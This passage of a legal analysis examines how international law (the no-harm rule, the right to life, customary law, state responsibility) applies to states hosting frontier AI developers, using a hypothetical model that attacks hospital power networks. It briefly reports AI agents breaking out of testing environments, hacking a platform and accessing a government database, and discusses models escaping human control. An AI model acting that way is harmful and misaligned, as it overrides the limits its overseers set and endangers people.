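In one version of the example incident, State A requires the developer to hand over the model before release. Government testers spend several weeks checking, among other things, whether it can attack hospital and electricity networks. They find nothing alarming and let the release go ahead. The model then does what they thought it couldn't. State A has a strong defence, since it made a serious effort and due diligence does not guarantee success. State B could still argue that the tests were shoddy or skipped an obvious danger.

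In the second version, State A tests nothing and has no power to demand the model. It truthfully says that it did not know what the model could do. It would probably lose, because it never assessed the risk and had no system for doing so.

Testing can also make State A's position worse. If the testers in the first version had found that the model could shut down hospitals, and officials had let the company release it unchanged, State B could use government records to prove that the officials knew of the danger. Whether the state knew of the danger was disputed in the Corfu Channel case.

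The United States shows how this might happen. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts that an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Officials can learn from early access what a model is capable of, and the withdrawal showed that they can take one off the market. Those are the first and third factors on Besson's list, and both raise what the United States would owe if a model its officials had examined went on to harm another country. This would hold even if the framework were called voluntary, because diligence depends on what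 a government knows and can do, however it came to know it.

A state is responsible for what it *should* have known, so it can't escape liability by choosing not to look for risks, as a cautious government lawyer might advise. The ICJ added in 2025 that states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess a risk. Coco and Dias similarly argue that the no-harm rule requires governments to keep up with new technology. A state that deliberately avoided such information would therefore be in breach for doing so.

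This answer is good but incomplete. Proving what a government should have known is harder than producing a memo that shows what it knew, and Besson notes that the ICJ does not always consider the "should have known" test. State A could also cite the UN norm on cyberattacks, which does not require governments to monitor everything on their networks. The comparison is weak because examining a handful of very large training runs is a far smaller task than watching a country's internet traffic. Still, governments would have some incentive not to look, which a treaty could remove by making tests compulsory, perhaps through a licensing clause.

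### Can a state be in breach before anyone is hurt?

Under the ICJ's climate opinion, a state can break the law by failing to act on a risk even if no harm follows. Earlier authorities were less favourable to State B.

Coco and Dias, writing before the opinion, thought that a state breaks the Corfu Channel rule only when an act against another state's rights occurs, and breaks the no-harm rule only once harm has happened and the state has failed to compensate the victim. At least the first of these views had support from the ICJ, which held in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Besson thinks that most duties of prevention work this way, though she concedes that the generalisation is open to doubt, and the Court said in that judgment that it was not laying down a rule for all of them.

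Under a partial exception in environmental law, a state could breach a procedural duty, such as the duty to assess a project, even if the project did no damage. Besson finds this division between procedural duties and the duty of prevention confusing and regrettable. Jutta Brunnée had argued that it was unnecessary, because a careless state already breaches the duty of prevention, whether or not harm follows. The climate opinion likewise held that a state can breach that duty through carelessness without causing harm, but it kept the two kinds of duty separate.

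The opinion is the more recent authority and fits AI better, because the worst harms from AI may be impossible to repair. If it applies to AI, then in the version without testing, State A is in breach as soon as a risky run begins, and State B can demand an assessment immediately. If a court followed the genocide case instead, State B might still be able to rely on the procedural duties.

An early win for State B would not guarantee it compensation later. In the genocide case, the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica but awarded Bosnia no money for it, because nobody had shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the killing. State B would likewise have to show that proper testing would have caught the danger and led State A to stop it. That would be hard to prove because State A ran no tests and would have no results to hand over.

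## Does the right to life require states to reduce catastrophic AI risk?

The no-harm rule is a duty that states owe to one another. It may give State B a claim, but it gives no direct claim to the families of the patients who died or to people in State A who face the same danger. Human rights treaties partly fill this gap because states owe the duties in them to individuals, including their own populations.

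The right to life probably requires a state that hosts frontier AI developers to assess and regulate the dangers their systems pose. A duty to prevent human extinction is much harder to derive from that right. People in other states may not be able to rely on the right at all, depending on which treaties the host state has joined.

### The duty to protect life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on civil liberties, forbids governments to take life arbitrarily and requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 European states, contains similar rules. These rules apply most obviously to governments that kill people themselves. In the example incident, State A's officials killed nobody, so the families would need to rely on the state's positive duty to protect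 people from others.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, explained this duty in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. States must exercise due diligence to protect life against "reasonably foreseeable threats" from private people and companies, even when the law does not treat their conduct as the state's own. A state can breach the duty even if nobody dies.

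The Committee also expects states to have contingency plans for disasters such as "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". The example incident closely resembles this, but the expectation applies most naturally to State B, whose own citizens could ask why its hospitals had no backup power. General comments do not bind states, although the ICJ said in 2010 that it gives the Committee's interpretations great weight.

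The European Court of Human Rights developed the positive duty case by case. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), a teacher fixated on a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The court held that the police breach Article 2 if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life and fail to take reasonable steps. It found no breach in this case because it was not convinced that the police had had enough warning.

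Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004) is a better precedent for AI. A methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried the homes below, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier, though nobody could have predicted which families would die. The court found a breach of Article 2 and held that states must regulate dangerous activities, whoever runs them. A government's failure to regulate a frontier model looks more like Turkey's failure to regulate the tip than like the failure of the police to protect one family.

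### From an uncertain extinction to a duty to regulate

Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, her introduction to a group of articles on AI and the right to life, found no in-depth research on how the two interact. Several of the articles she introduced were about autonomous weapons. The most ambitious attempt to apply the right to frontier AI is by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

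1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle belongs to general international law, not just environmental law, so uncertainty about AI does not excuse delay.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats that private companies create, and even from threats that no human controls.
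4. Human rights bodies have interpreted that obligation in a precautionary way, so states must act against grave threats before anyone has proved them.
5. States must therefore assess the risk of extinction and regulate AI development to reduce it, whether a public body or a company does the developing.

They also suggest requiring developers to show that a product is safe before selling it, but concede that this version of precaution does not yet have enough international support. If an AI system killed people without causing human extinction, they think the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible.

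The first premise is modest, given that more than a third of researchers in a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The third premise is also sound, because the European Court has applied the duty to mudslides, which shows that the threat does not have to come from a person. A model that had escaped its developer's control would therefore qualify.

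The second premise is doubtful, because the ICJ has never accepted precaution as a customary rule in its own right. But the argument doesn't need that premise if human rights bodies have already built precaution into the right to life, so the fourth premise matters most.

### Foreseeable, or real and immediate?

The Human Rights Committee requires a threat to be reasonably foreseeable, but not imminent. Druzin and colleagues cite Daniel Billy v. Australia (2022), in which the Committee considered a complaint from Torres Strait islanders about sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. The islanders won on other rights but lost on the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. The case shows that the Committee will consider a complaint about a distant threat, but that such a complaint is hard to win.

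The European standard is stricter. The leading case is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), which an association of older Swiss women and four individuals brought to the European Court of Human Rights over their government's climate policy. The court confirmed that Article 2 applies to a dangerous activity only if there is a "real and imminent" risk to life. It relaxed this test for climate change, where a serious, genuine and "sufficiently ascertainable" threat could be enough if it was reasonably close in place and time. The court found a breach of Article 8, which protects private and family life, and did not decide the case under Article 2.

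The extinction risk from AI probably could not meet the relaxed test yet. The court had evidence that heatwaves had already caused tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe, and Switzerland did not dispute the science. There is no comparable record for a loss of control over AI.

Druzin and colleagues reply that the European Court has applied the duty to dangers that had not yet materialised, such as those posed by a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. But engineers understood those dangers. They knew that methane at a waste site could explode, but not when it would explode or whom it would kill. With AI, experts disagree about whether extinction can happen at all. The Human Rights Committee was also discussing the environment when it expressly endorsed a precautionary approach.

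The Committee has come closest to the position of Druzin and colleagues when addressing autonomous weapons. It thinks states should not develop or operate these weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This effectively puts the burden of proof on the developer, as they would like, but it applies to machines whose purpose is to kill. Applying the same rule to a general-purpose model would be a big step.

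A cyberattack on hospitals is much easier to bring within the right to life than extinction is. The hacking incidents that AI companies have disclosed make such an attack foreseeable, and the Committee's list of disasters already includes cyberattacks on essential services. A lawyer seeking to establish a duty to regulate frontier AI would therefore do better to argue from the risk of such an attack. That duty would mostly require measures that would also reduce the risk of extinction, such as testing models and having the power to stop a release.

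### A threat to everyone

The right to life can cover a danger that threatens all of humanity. In an older comment, collected in its *General Comments and Recommendations*, the UN Human Rights Committee described the design, testing and possession of nuclear weapons as among the greatest threats to that right. But a state can owe a duty that no individual can enforce. In 1993 the Committee rejected a complaint by several thousand Dutch residents about nuclear cruise missiles because the residents were not victims of an actual or imminent violation.

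The European Court has the same difficulty. It does not hear complaints brought purely in the public interest, and it worried that almost anyone could claim to be a victim of climate change. It therefore required individuals to show that they were highly exposed to the harm and had a pressing need for personal protection. It called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it.

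This test would be close to impossible to meet for a risk of extinction, because it is designed to identify people who are in more danger than the rest of the population, and extinction would endanger everyone equally. Rather perversely, a danger to one neighbourhood could support a claim when a danger to the whole species could not.

However, the court allowed the Swiss association, which had more than 2,000 members, to bring the case without showing that any of them met the test for individuals. To qualify, an association must be lawfully established, exist to defend the human rights of the people affected, and be genuinely representative of them. A group campaigning against AI risk could meet these conditions. But the court justified this exception by citing the special features of climate change, including the burden it places on later generations, and relied on treaties in which states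 had already recognised the problem. It might not extend the exception to AI without a similar treaty.

The court said that its restrictions do not affect people who have already suffered a specific loss, so they would not stop a claim after a disaster. If the model had also cut the power to a hospital in State A, the families of patients who died there could sue State A in the ordinary way.

Future people have no claim of their own, because the court held in the Swiss case that states owe their obligations under the Convention to people who are alive now and within their jurisdiction. It did cite later generations as a reason for judges to be suspicious of short-term politics. Some people think extinction would be uniquely bad because of all the lives that would never begin, and the right to life does not cover that loss. But this hardly weakens the case for regulation, because extinction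 would also kill everyone now alive.

### How much governments may decide for themselves

Courts give governments wide freedom in how they protect life. The European Court accepted that climate change might pose an existential risk in the long run, but still held that weighing the competing interests was mainly a matter for democratic politics, under court supervision. It gave Switzerland little latitude over whether to pursue serious climate goals, but wide latitude over how to meet them. It limited the latitude on goals partly because there was a general consensus about the stakes and states had accepted targets, whereas governments have not agreed to any such targets for AI.

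A court would therefore be unlikely to order State A to adopt a compute threshold, or to keep every model off the market until its developer had proved it safe. It could more easily find a breach if State A had no law on frontier AI and had never assessed the danger. According to Druzin and colleagues, the European Court's cases require states to keep assessing a dangerous activity and to regulate its licensing, operation and supervision. This is the most defensible part of their conclusion. The duty is close to what the no-harm rule would require, but under the right to life State A would also owe it to its own people.

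### Victims on the other side of the border

Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's "jurisdiction". The patients in State B have never been to State A, so they would have to show that State A had jurisdiction over them anyway. Human rights bodies disagree about whether a state can have jurisdiction over people in that position.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, looks at who controls the source of the harm. Druzin and colleagues quote its 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, under which states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities that originate in their territory. In Sacchi v. Argentina (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took the same approach to a complaint that sixteen children brought against five states over greenhouse gas emissions. The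 Committee accepted that a state can have jurisdiction over children abroad whom its emissions foreseeably harm, but it rejected the complaint because the children had not first gone to the national courts.

The Human Rights Committee similarly takes the view that a state must ensure that activities on its territory are consistent with the right to life if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. It expressly includes the activities of companies.

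On the same day as the Swiss judgment, the European Court of Human Rights (2024) rejected this approach in Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) describes the applicants as six young people from Portugal who complained about heatwaves and wildfires. They argued that the other states controlled their interests, if not their persons. The court held that a state must have control over the person, and that merely affecting somebody abroad through its decisions is not enough. Otherwise almost anyone in the world could bring a claim against any European government, which would turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty". The complaint against Portugal also failed because the applicants had not tried the Portuguese courts.

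The two approaches lead to opposite answers in the example incident. State A controlled the company and the data centre, which is enough under the Inter-American test. The harm was also fairly direct, since the model itself attacked the hospitals. The families would still have to try State A's courts first, and to prove that State A had been careless. Under the European test, their case would fail before the court considered what State A had done, because State A never controlled the patients.

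The families could try to distinguish Duarte Agostinho. The court reasoned in part that emissions come from farms, homes and factories everywhere, and that their effects are too diffuse to trace. A frontier model comes from one company in one country, and an investigator might be able to trace an attack to it, so the worry about unlimited claims is much weaker for AI. But the requirement of control over the person was settled law before the climate cases, and the court called the alternative a "radical departure" from it. A chamber of the same court would probably follow Duarte Agostinho.

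As a result, if the same blackout killed one patient on each side of the border, the family in State A could sue but the family in State B could not, even though the same carelessness caused both deaths. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, makes a similar point about emissions, calling it an "odd result" that conduct can be attributable to a state that has no jurisdiction over the people harmed. The European Court answers that rules on cross-border damage mainly govern relations between states. State B could still bring its own claim under the no-harm rule, but its citizens would depend on their government to do so.

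The more generous tests have little practical reach in the countries that host the most advanced AI developers, where families would need them most. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and it has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory. It has not ratified the American Convention. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

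### The UN human rights chief's red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has gone further than any of these bodies on AI. In *HRC63*, his speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) said he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and said he would write to AI companies urging them to reduce the risks.

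The speech does not bind anyone. The Human Rights Council is a body of 47 governments, separate from the expert committee that monitors the Covenant, and The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes that even the Council cannot bind states. Türk was speaking as an official, so his words are not state practice, *opinio juris* or soft law adopted by governments. In his remarks on AI, he asked states to create red lines, without citing a treaty or arguing that the right to life already contains them. He also cannot assume that the most important governments will listen, since Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that Moscow and Washington opposed his second term.

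Like the warnings from technology leaders, the speech would be more useful as evidence of what a government had been told. It would show this better for the risks Türk described concretely, such as a model escaping its testing environment, than for the risk of extinction.

### Human rights limits on the treaty itself

Human rights law would also restrict what State A could do to developers, their employees and their customers. If State A joined the example treaty, its inspections could interfere with the right to privacy under Article 17 of the Covenant and Article 8 of the European Convention. Its licences could interfere with freedom of expression if they stopped researchers from publishing. They could also interfere with the freedom of scientific research, which states must respect under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

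These rights are not absolute. The exact wording varies from treaty to treaty, but a government that wants to restrict them generally has to pass three tests:

- **Legality.** A published law must authorise the measure, and must be precise enough for people to foresee how officials will use it.
- **Necessity.** The measure must serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and no less intrusive measure would do the job.
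- **Proportionality.** The benefit must justify the intrusion, taking account of any safeguards.

Protecting life is clearly a legitimate aim, and the duty to protect it gives State A a good reason to inspect, but the inspections must still pass the other tests.

Suppose a company's licence allows a training run of a certain size, and another party suspects that the company has exceeded it. The inspectors want to enter the data centre, check the records of how much computation the chips performed, read the training code, copy employees' messages and look through customers' conversations with an earlier model.

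The example treaty provides only that inspectors may enter data centres and examine code. This is too vague to satisfy the legality test by itself, because it does not limit when they may come, what they may copy or who may see the copies. State A would need a statute that set these limits. The clause also does not mention messages or customer data, so inspectors would have no legal basis for taking them.

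Suppose State A passes a statute that covers everything on the inspectors' list. Whether each request is necessary then depends on what the inspectors are trying to find out. If they only need to know the size of the run, the computation records may be enough, without reading the code. If the records look false or incomplete, reading the code becomes much easier to justify. Employees' messages might be necessary if there were specific evidence that managers had hidden part of the run. Customers' conversations seem unlikely to add anything, so that request should fail.

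Proportionality depends mostly on the safeguards. In Société Colas Est v. France (2002), competition inspectors had entered construction companies' offices and taken several thousand documents. The European Court found a breach of Article 8 because the inspectors had very wide powers and no judge had authorised the searches. State A's inspection should be proportionate if a judge approves it in advance, the inspectors read the code on the company's premises without taking a copy, and the company can challenge the inspection afterwards. If an inspection is too urgent to wait for a judge's approval, prompt review afterwards would matter more.

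The same case shows that a company can rely on the European Convention in its own name. Under the Covenant, only individuals can complain, so the objections would have to come from employees or customers.

A licence condition that forbids a company to publish a model or its research findings is a limit on speech, while a limit on how much computation the company may use is not obviously one. State A could probably defend such a condition for a model that testers had found capable of disabling hospitals. A ban on publishing anything about frontier models would be much harder to defend, partly because outside researchers need some of that information to find dangers the developer has missed. Scientific freedom is also a reason to set the compute threshold high, so that ordinary university research does not need a licence. If State A refuses a licence, it should give reasons and allow an appeal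 to a court. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether officials had refused it because the model was dangerous or because they disliked the applicant.

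## Are declarations and state practice creating new customary law on AI?

Governments have issued many resolutions and declarations about AI since 2023, but as of December 2026 these have not created a new customary rule, although a duty to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is fairly close. If there were a new rule, State B could rely on it directly instead of arguing that a rule older than frontier AI, such as the no-harm rule or the right to life, extends to it. The declarations may still matter in court, because judges can use them when they apply the older rules.

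### How lawyers identify custom

The standard guide is a set of sixteen conclusions that the ILC completed in 2018. The conclusions, which appear in the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), require separate evidence of general practice and of *opinio juris*. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. It can include statements as well as physical acts, such as diplomatic letters, legislation, court decisions and votes at the UN.

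Only the conduct of states, and sometimes of international organisations, can create custom. Companies do most of the safety testing of frontier models, but their testing isn't state practice, however common it becomes.

The ILC's commentary, *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), adds that lawyers must look closely at "specially affected States", those most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. A rule on foreign investment, for example, depends on the practice of countries that export capital and countries that receive it. By analogy, a rule on frontier AI would depend on the practice of the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, and of countries exposed to the harm, like State B. According to the commentary, the term does not refer to a state's power. Even so, a rule on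 training frontier models would lack most of the relevant practice if the United States and China both rejected it.

A state can escape a new customary rule by being a persistent objector. It must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make the objection known to other states, and keep objecting. If a significant number of states object, the rule never forms.

General Assembly resolutions cannot create custom by themselves, but they are stronger evidence of it if they are presented as statements of existing law and no state votes against them. Their exact wording and the explanations governments give when they vote also matter. A resolution does not prove that a customary rule exists if states do not behave as it recommends.

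### Could custom form as fast as AI develops?

People who hope customary law on AI will form quickly can point to the space race. When Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, passed over other countries in 1957, no government protested a violation of its airspace. In 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, four years before a treaty included many of the same principles. The lawyer Bin Cheng argued in 1965 that such resolutions could create "instant" custom. In his view *opinio juris* was the only essential element, and a unanimous vote could prove it without years of practice.

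The ILC, however, says in its commentary that there is "no such thing as 'instant custom'". No fixed period is necessary, but the ILC holds that some time must pass for a practice to emerge.

AI would be a poor candidate for instant customary law even if Cheng were right that such law can exist. The 1963 declaration on outer space described its contents as legal principles, and both space powers supported it. Satellites were also already crossing borders without protest, so there was some state practice to support the declaration. The resolutions on AI have also had wide support, but they are not worded as statements of new law.

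### What governments have said so far

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI was 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States led the negotiations, more than 120 states co-sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. That support was impressive, but the Assembly asked very little of states. On testing, it only encouraged them, "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities, to promote safe AI by "encouraging effective measures" to test systems before deployment.

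Another, firmer paragraph of the resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". But states already had to comply with human rights law, whatever technology they used. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), concludes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules.

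The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), contains even less that could become custom. It created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose reports must be "non-prescriptive", and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss cooperation. Both resolutions exclude military AI, so neither is evidence of a rule about weapons.

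The first full Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the governments' statements. Those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in international human rights law. Those of Japan and of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The main shared theme was access to the technology. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General announced a child safety pledge, a fund and other initiatives at the meeting. None of this is much evidence of a shared belief that the law already restricts frontier AI. The next Dialogue, in New York in 2027, may provide more, because its chairs must consult governments on "common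 understandings" about priorities.

Governments have also issued declarations at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 states, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on the need for risk-based policies, including safety testing. But China did not join the ministerial statement at Seoul in 2024, and the United States and United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but its initiatives were voluntary.

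The declarations on military AI have a similar history. In 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. A separate series of conferences produced another declaration in February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, and the United States and China declined.

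Attention to AI has grown much faster than agreement about it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 raised AI, up from five four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that discussion of AI must not "drift toward global governance". According to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025), he had told the Council a year earlier that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

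These remarks do not make the United States a persistent objector to every possible rule on AI. The ILC requires an objection to be unambiguous, and Kratsios was objecting to international institutions. A government can accept a duty to test its models and still refuse to let a UN agency supervise the tests. The United States gave a much better example of an objection to a particular rule in its 2021 statement on cyberspace, when it denied that a general duty of due diligence had been established.

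### The American and Chinese statements on human control

The most striking statements came from two summits between President Xi and President Trump in autumn 2026. At the White House in September, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi repeated that AI should remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

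After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by "SI" (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the White House's preferred term for AI.

The agreement has several weaknesses as evidence of custom, although it sounds like the beginning of a rule and comes from the two most important states. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) traces it to remarks Bessent made to CNBC after returning from Shenzhen. He said that humans "should" be involved, but did not suggest that the law requires it. He was also reporting China's position as well as his own government's, and a lawyer would want Beijing to confirm it.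 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the agreement as covering major military strikes and adds that neither side has explained how it would work. This matters because a human who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved" but may not control very much.

### Why "voluntary" counts against a rule

A government that calls a practice voluntary means that it could lawfully stop, so it is not accepting a legal duty. In the ILC's view, a practice that states feel legally free to ignore does not contribute to customary law, unless the rule itself gives them that choice. For example, states consistently roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but no law requires them to.

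States can say that a declaration is not legally binding and still think that some of the duties it describes exist outside it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding, but lawyers widely accept that some of its provisions are now custom. Calling the *conduct* voluntary makes a customary rule harder to prove, because it denies that there is any duty to behave that way. The UN's cyber norms describe the conduct as voluntary, and so do most government statements about testing AI.

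Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* describes the five draft conclusions on non-legally binding international agreements that the Commission provisionally adopted in 2026. Under these, whether an agreement binds depends on what the participants intended, and a statement in the text that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the question. Oyarzábal had opposed a similar qualifying word, "generally", because it would invite people to look behind a clear statement of intent. The Commission kept a qualifier because another clause, such as one on settling disputes, might contradict the statement.

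The draft covers only written agreements, so an understanding like the one Bessent described would fall outside it unless the two governments wrote it down. An oral agreement can still bind states, but only if they intend it to, and nothing Bessent said suggests that the two governments did.

The Commission's draft also defines these agreements as ones that do not "as such" create rights or obligations. Members included "as such" because an agreement without binding force may still have legal consequences, and several mentioned that it could play a role in forming custom. Oyarzábal doubts that states can turn a non-binding text into a treaty by following it for years, but he thinks their conduct might create a separate obligation with the same content.

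### Four possible rules

The term "human control" covers at least three rules, and the evidence for each is different. People who think that custom on AI is emerging often treat them as one. The table also includes a duty to test models.

| Possible rule | Practice | Words showing legal belief | Objectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans must control nuclear launches | Four nuclear powers have affirmed it; no state is known to have done otherwise | Policy commitments only | The United States and Russia opposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Not custom, but the closest |
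| Humans must control all uses of force | Mixed; states already use weapons with some autonomy | Agreement that existing law applies to military AI | Several military powers resist a new binding rule | Not custom |
| States must have frontier models tested before release | Compulsory in some places, voluntary in others | Mostly "encourage" and "voluntary" | The United States opposes global governance, but not testing itself | Not custom |
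| States must prevent AI from escaping human control | Very little | Political appeals | No state defends uncontrolled AI, but the United States resists international curbs | Not custom as a separate rule |

**Nuclear launches.** The United States, United Kingdom and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in 2024. These are four of the nine nuclear-armed states, which are the states specially affected, and their position is consistent. But they have presented it as a policy rather than a legal obligation. The first version of the American declaration on military AI, in February 2023, included a commitment on nuclear weapons, but the version published that November left it out.

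In late 2025 the United States and Russia also voted against a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Their votes make it harder to argue that they accept a legal duty, though voting against a whole resolution doesn't prove that they want machines to launch missiles. Secrecy also makes it harder to show that a customary rule exists, because other countries' silence counts as acceptance only if they know about a practice, and they know little about how nuclear command systems work.

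As with the non-use of nuclear weapons in the ICJ's 1996 opinion, states show restraint but do not agree that the law requires it. This gap would be fairly easy to close. If the nuclear powers stated publicly that international law requires human control of launches, and no state objected, the case for a customary rule would be strong.

**Other uses of force.** It is hard to identify a consistent practice here because states do not agree on what human control means. Klare reports that Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council that autonomous weapons had been used in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, the first such use between nuclear-armed states. This doesn't show that states have rejected human control, because "autonomous" covers a wide range of weapons, including some that leave important decisions to people.

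Hickok and colleagues point to General Assembly resolutions stressing that international law applies to military AI. The resolutions are good evidence of legal belief, but only of the belief that the existing law of war applies, which most states already accepted. Negotiations on autonomous weapons continue, and many of the states that want a treaty do so because they think the present rules are not specific enough.

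A rule requiring **testing before release** would help State B most. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and China requires security assessments of some AI services before they reach the public. These laws are state practice, but a national law is good evidence of *opinio juris* only if the government believes international law requires it. The EU's law is based on its power to regulate its own market, and China's assessments largely aim to control content.

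American practice has changed repeatedly. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in 2025, and the 2026 framework for early access to models is voluntary. Under the ILC's conclusions, such inconsistency can reduce the weight given to a state's practice. Because the United States hosts so many frontier developers, the practice would be hard to call general without American participation.

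**Escape from human control.** No government claims a right to let AI escape, but that isn't enough to create a customary rule against it. States must also abstain because they think the law forbids it. In the Lotus case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor refused to infer a customary rule from the rarity of prosecutions of foreign sailors for collisions at sea, because nothing showed that states had felt obliged not to prosecute.

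Governments have also had real incidents to respond to. The Center on International Cooperation describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Disclosing an intrusion is a much weaker act than alleging a breach of international law. If governments began to allege breaches by the host state, and the host state accepted that it had a duty to prevent such incidents, custom could develop quite quickly. An accusation that relied on the no-harm rule, however, would strengthen that rule's application to AI without creating a new rule.

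### What declarations can do without becoming custom

Even if the declarations have not created new custom, they may still have legal effect, because courts use non-binding texts to interpret binding rules. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take into account any later agreement between a treaty's parties on its meaning, even if that agreement is not itself a treaty. The ILC's members accept this role for non-binding agreements but, according to Santalova, are more cautious about estoppel, a doctrine that can prevent a state from going back on a position that another state has relied on.

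This argument works best when the same states joined both the treaty and the declaration. The 28 states at Bletchley could not reinterpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on behalf of its more than 170 parties.

Declarations probably have more influence on the standard of care. The ICJ made clear in its climate opinion that judges can consider non-binding standards when deciding whether a state showed due diligence. Suppose State A endorsed a summit declaration calling for safety testing of frontier models, then let its developer release the model in the example incident untested. State B could not claim that State A had broken the declaration, but if the no-harm rule covers AI, it could use the declaration to show that State A knew about this kind of risk and that governments regarded testing as a sensible precaution.

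Some governments would object that this imposes a binding duty they never formally accepted. If every political statement can be cited in court, they may sign fewer of them or make them vaguer. Oyarzábal similarly worries that clarifying the legal effects of these texts could deprive states of an instrument they find useful.

The objection is reasonable but doesn't defeat the argument. The obligation would come from the no-harm rule, and the declaration would only help a judge decide what reasonable care involves. Refusing to sign would not protect State A much, because the test is what a reasonable government would have done. Other governments' conduct is better evidence of that than their signatures, even if they call the conduct voluntary.

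## When is a state legally responsible for harm caused by AI?

A state is responsible for harm caused by AI if its own conduct broke one of its international obligations. That is usually easy to show when an army uses the system. When a private company develops it, as in the example incident, the state is rarely responsible for what the company or the model did, but it may be responsible for failing to prevent the harm. If the state took proper care, general international law does not require it to compensate the victims, even if many people died.

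The main rules are in the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law. State B must establish both attribution and a breach.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, such as an army, ministry, police force or court, counts as the conduct of the state. Article 7 adds that this holds even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so if an officer uses an AI targeting system against orders, that is still the state's conduct.

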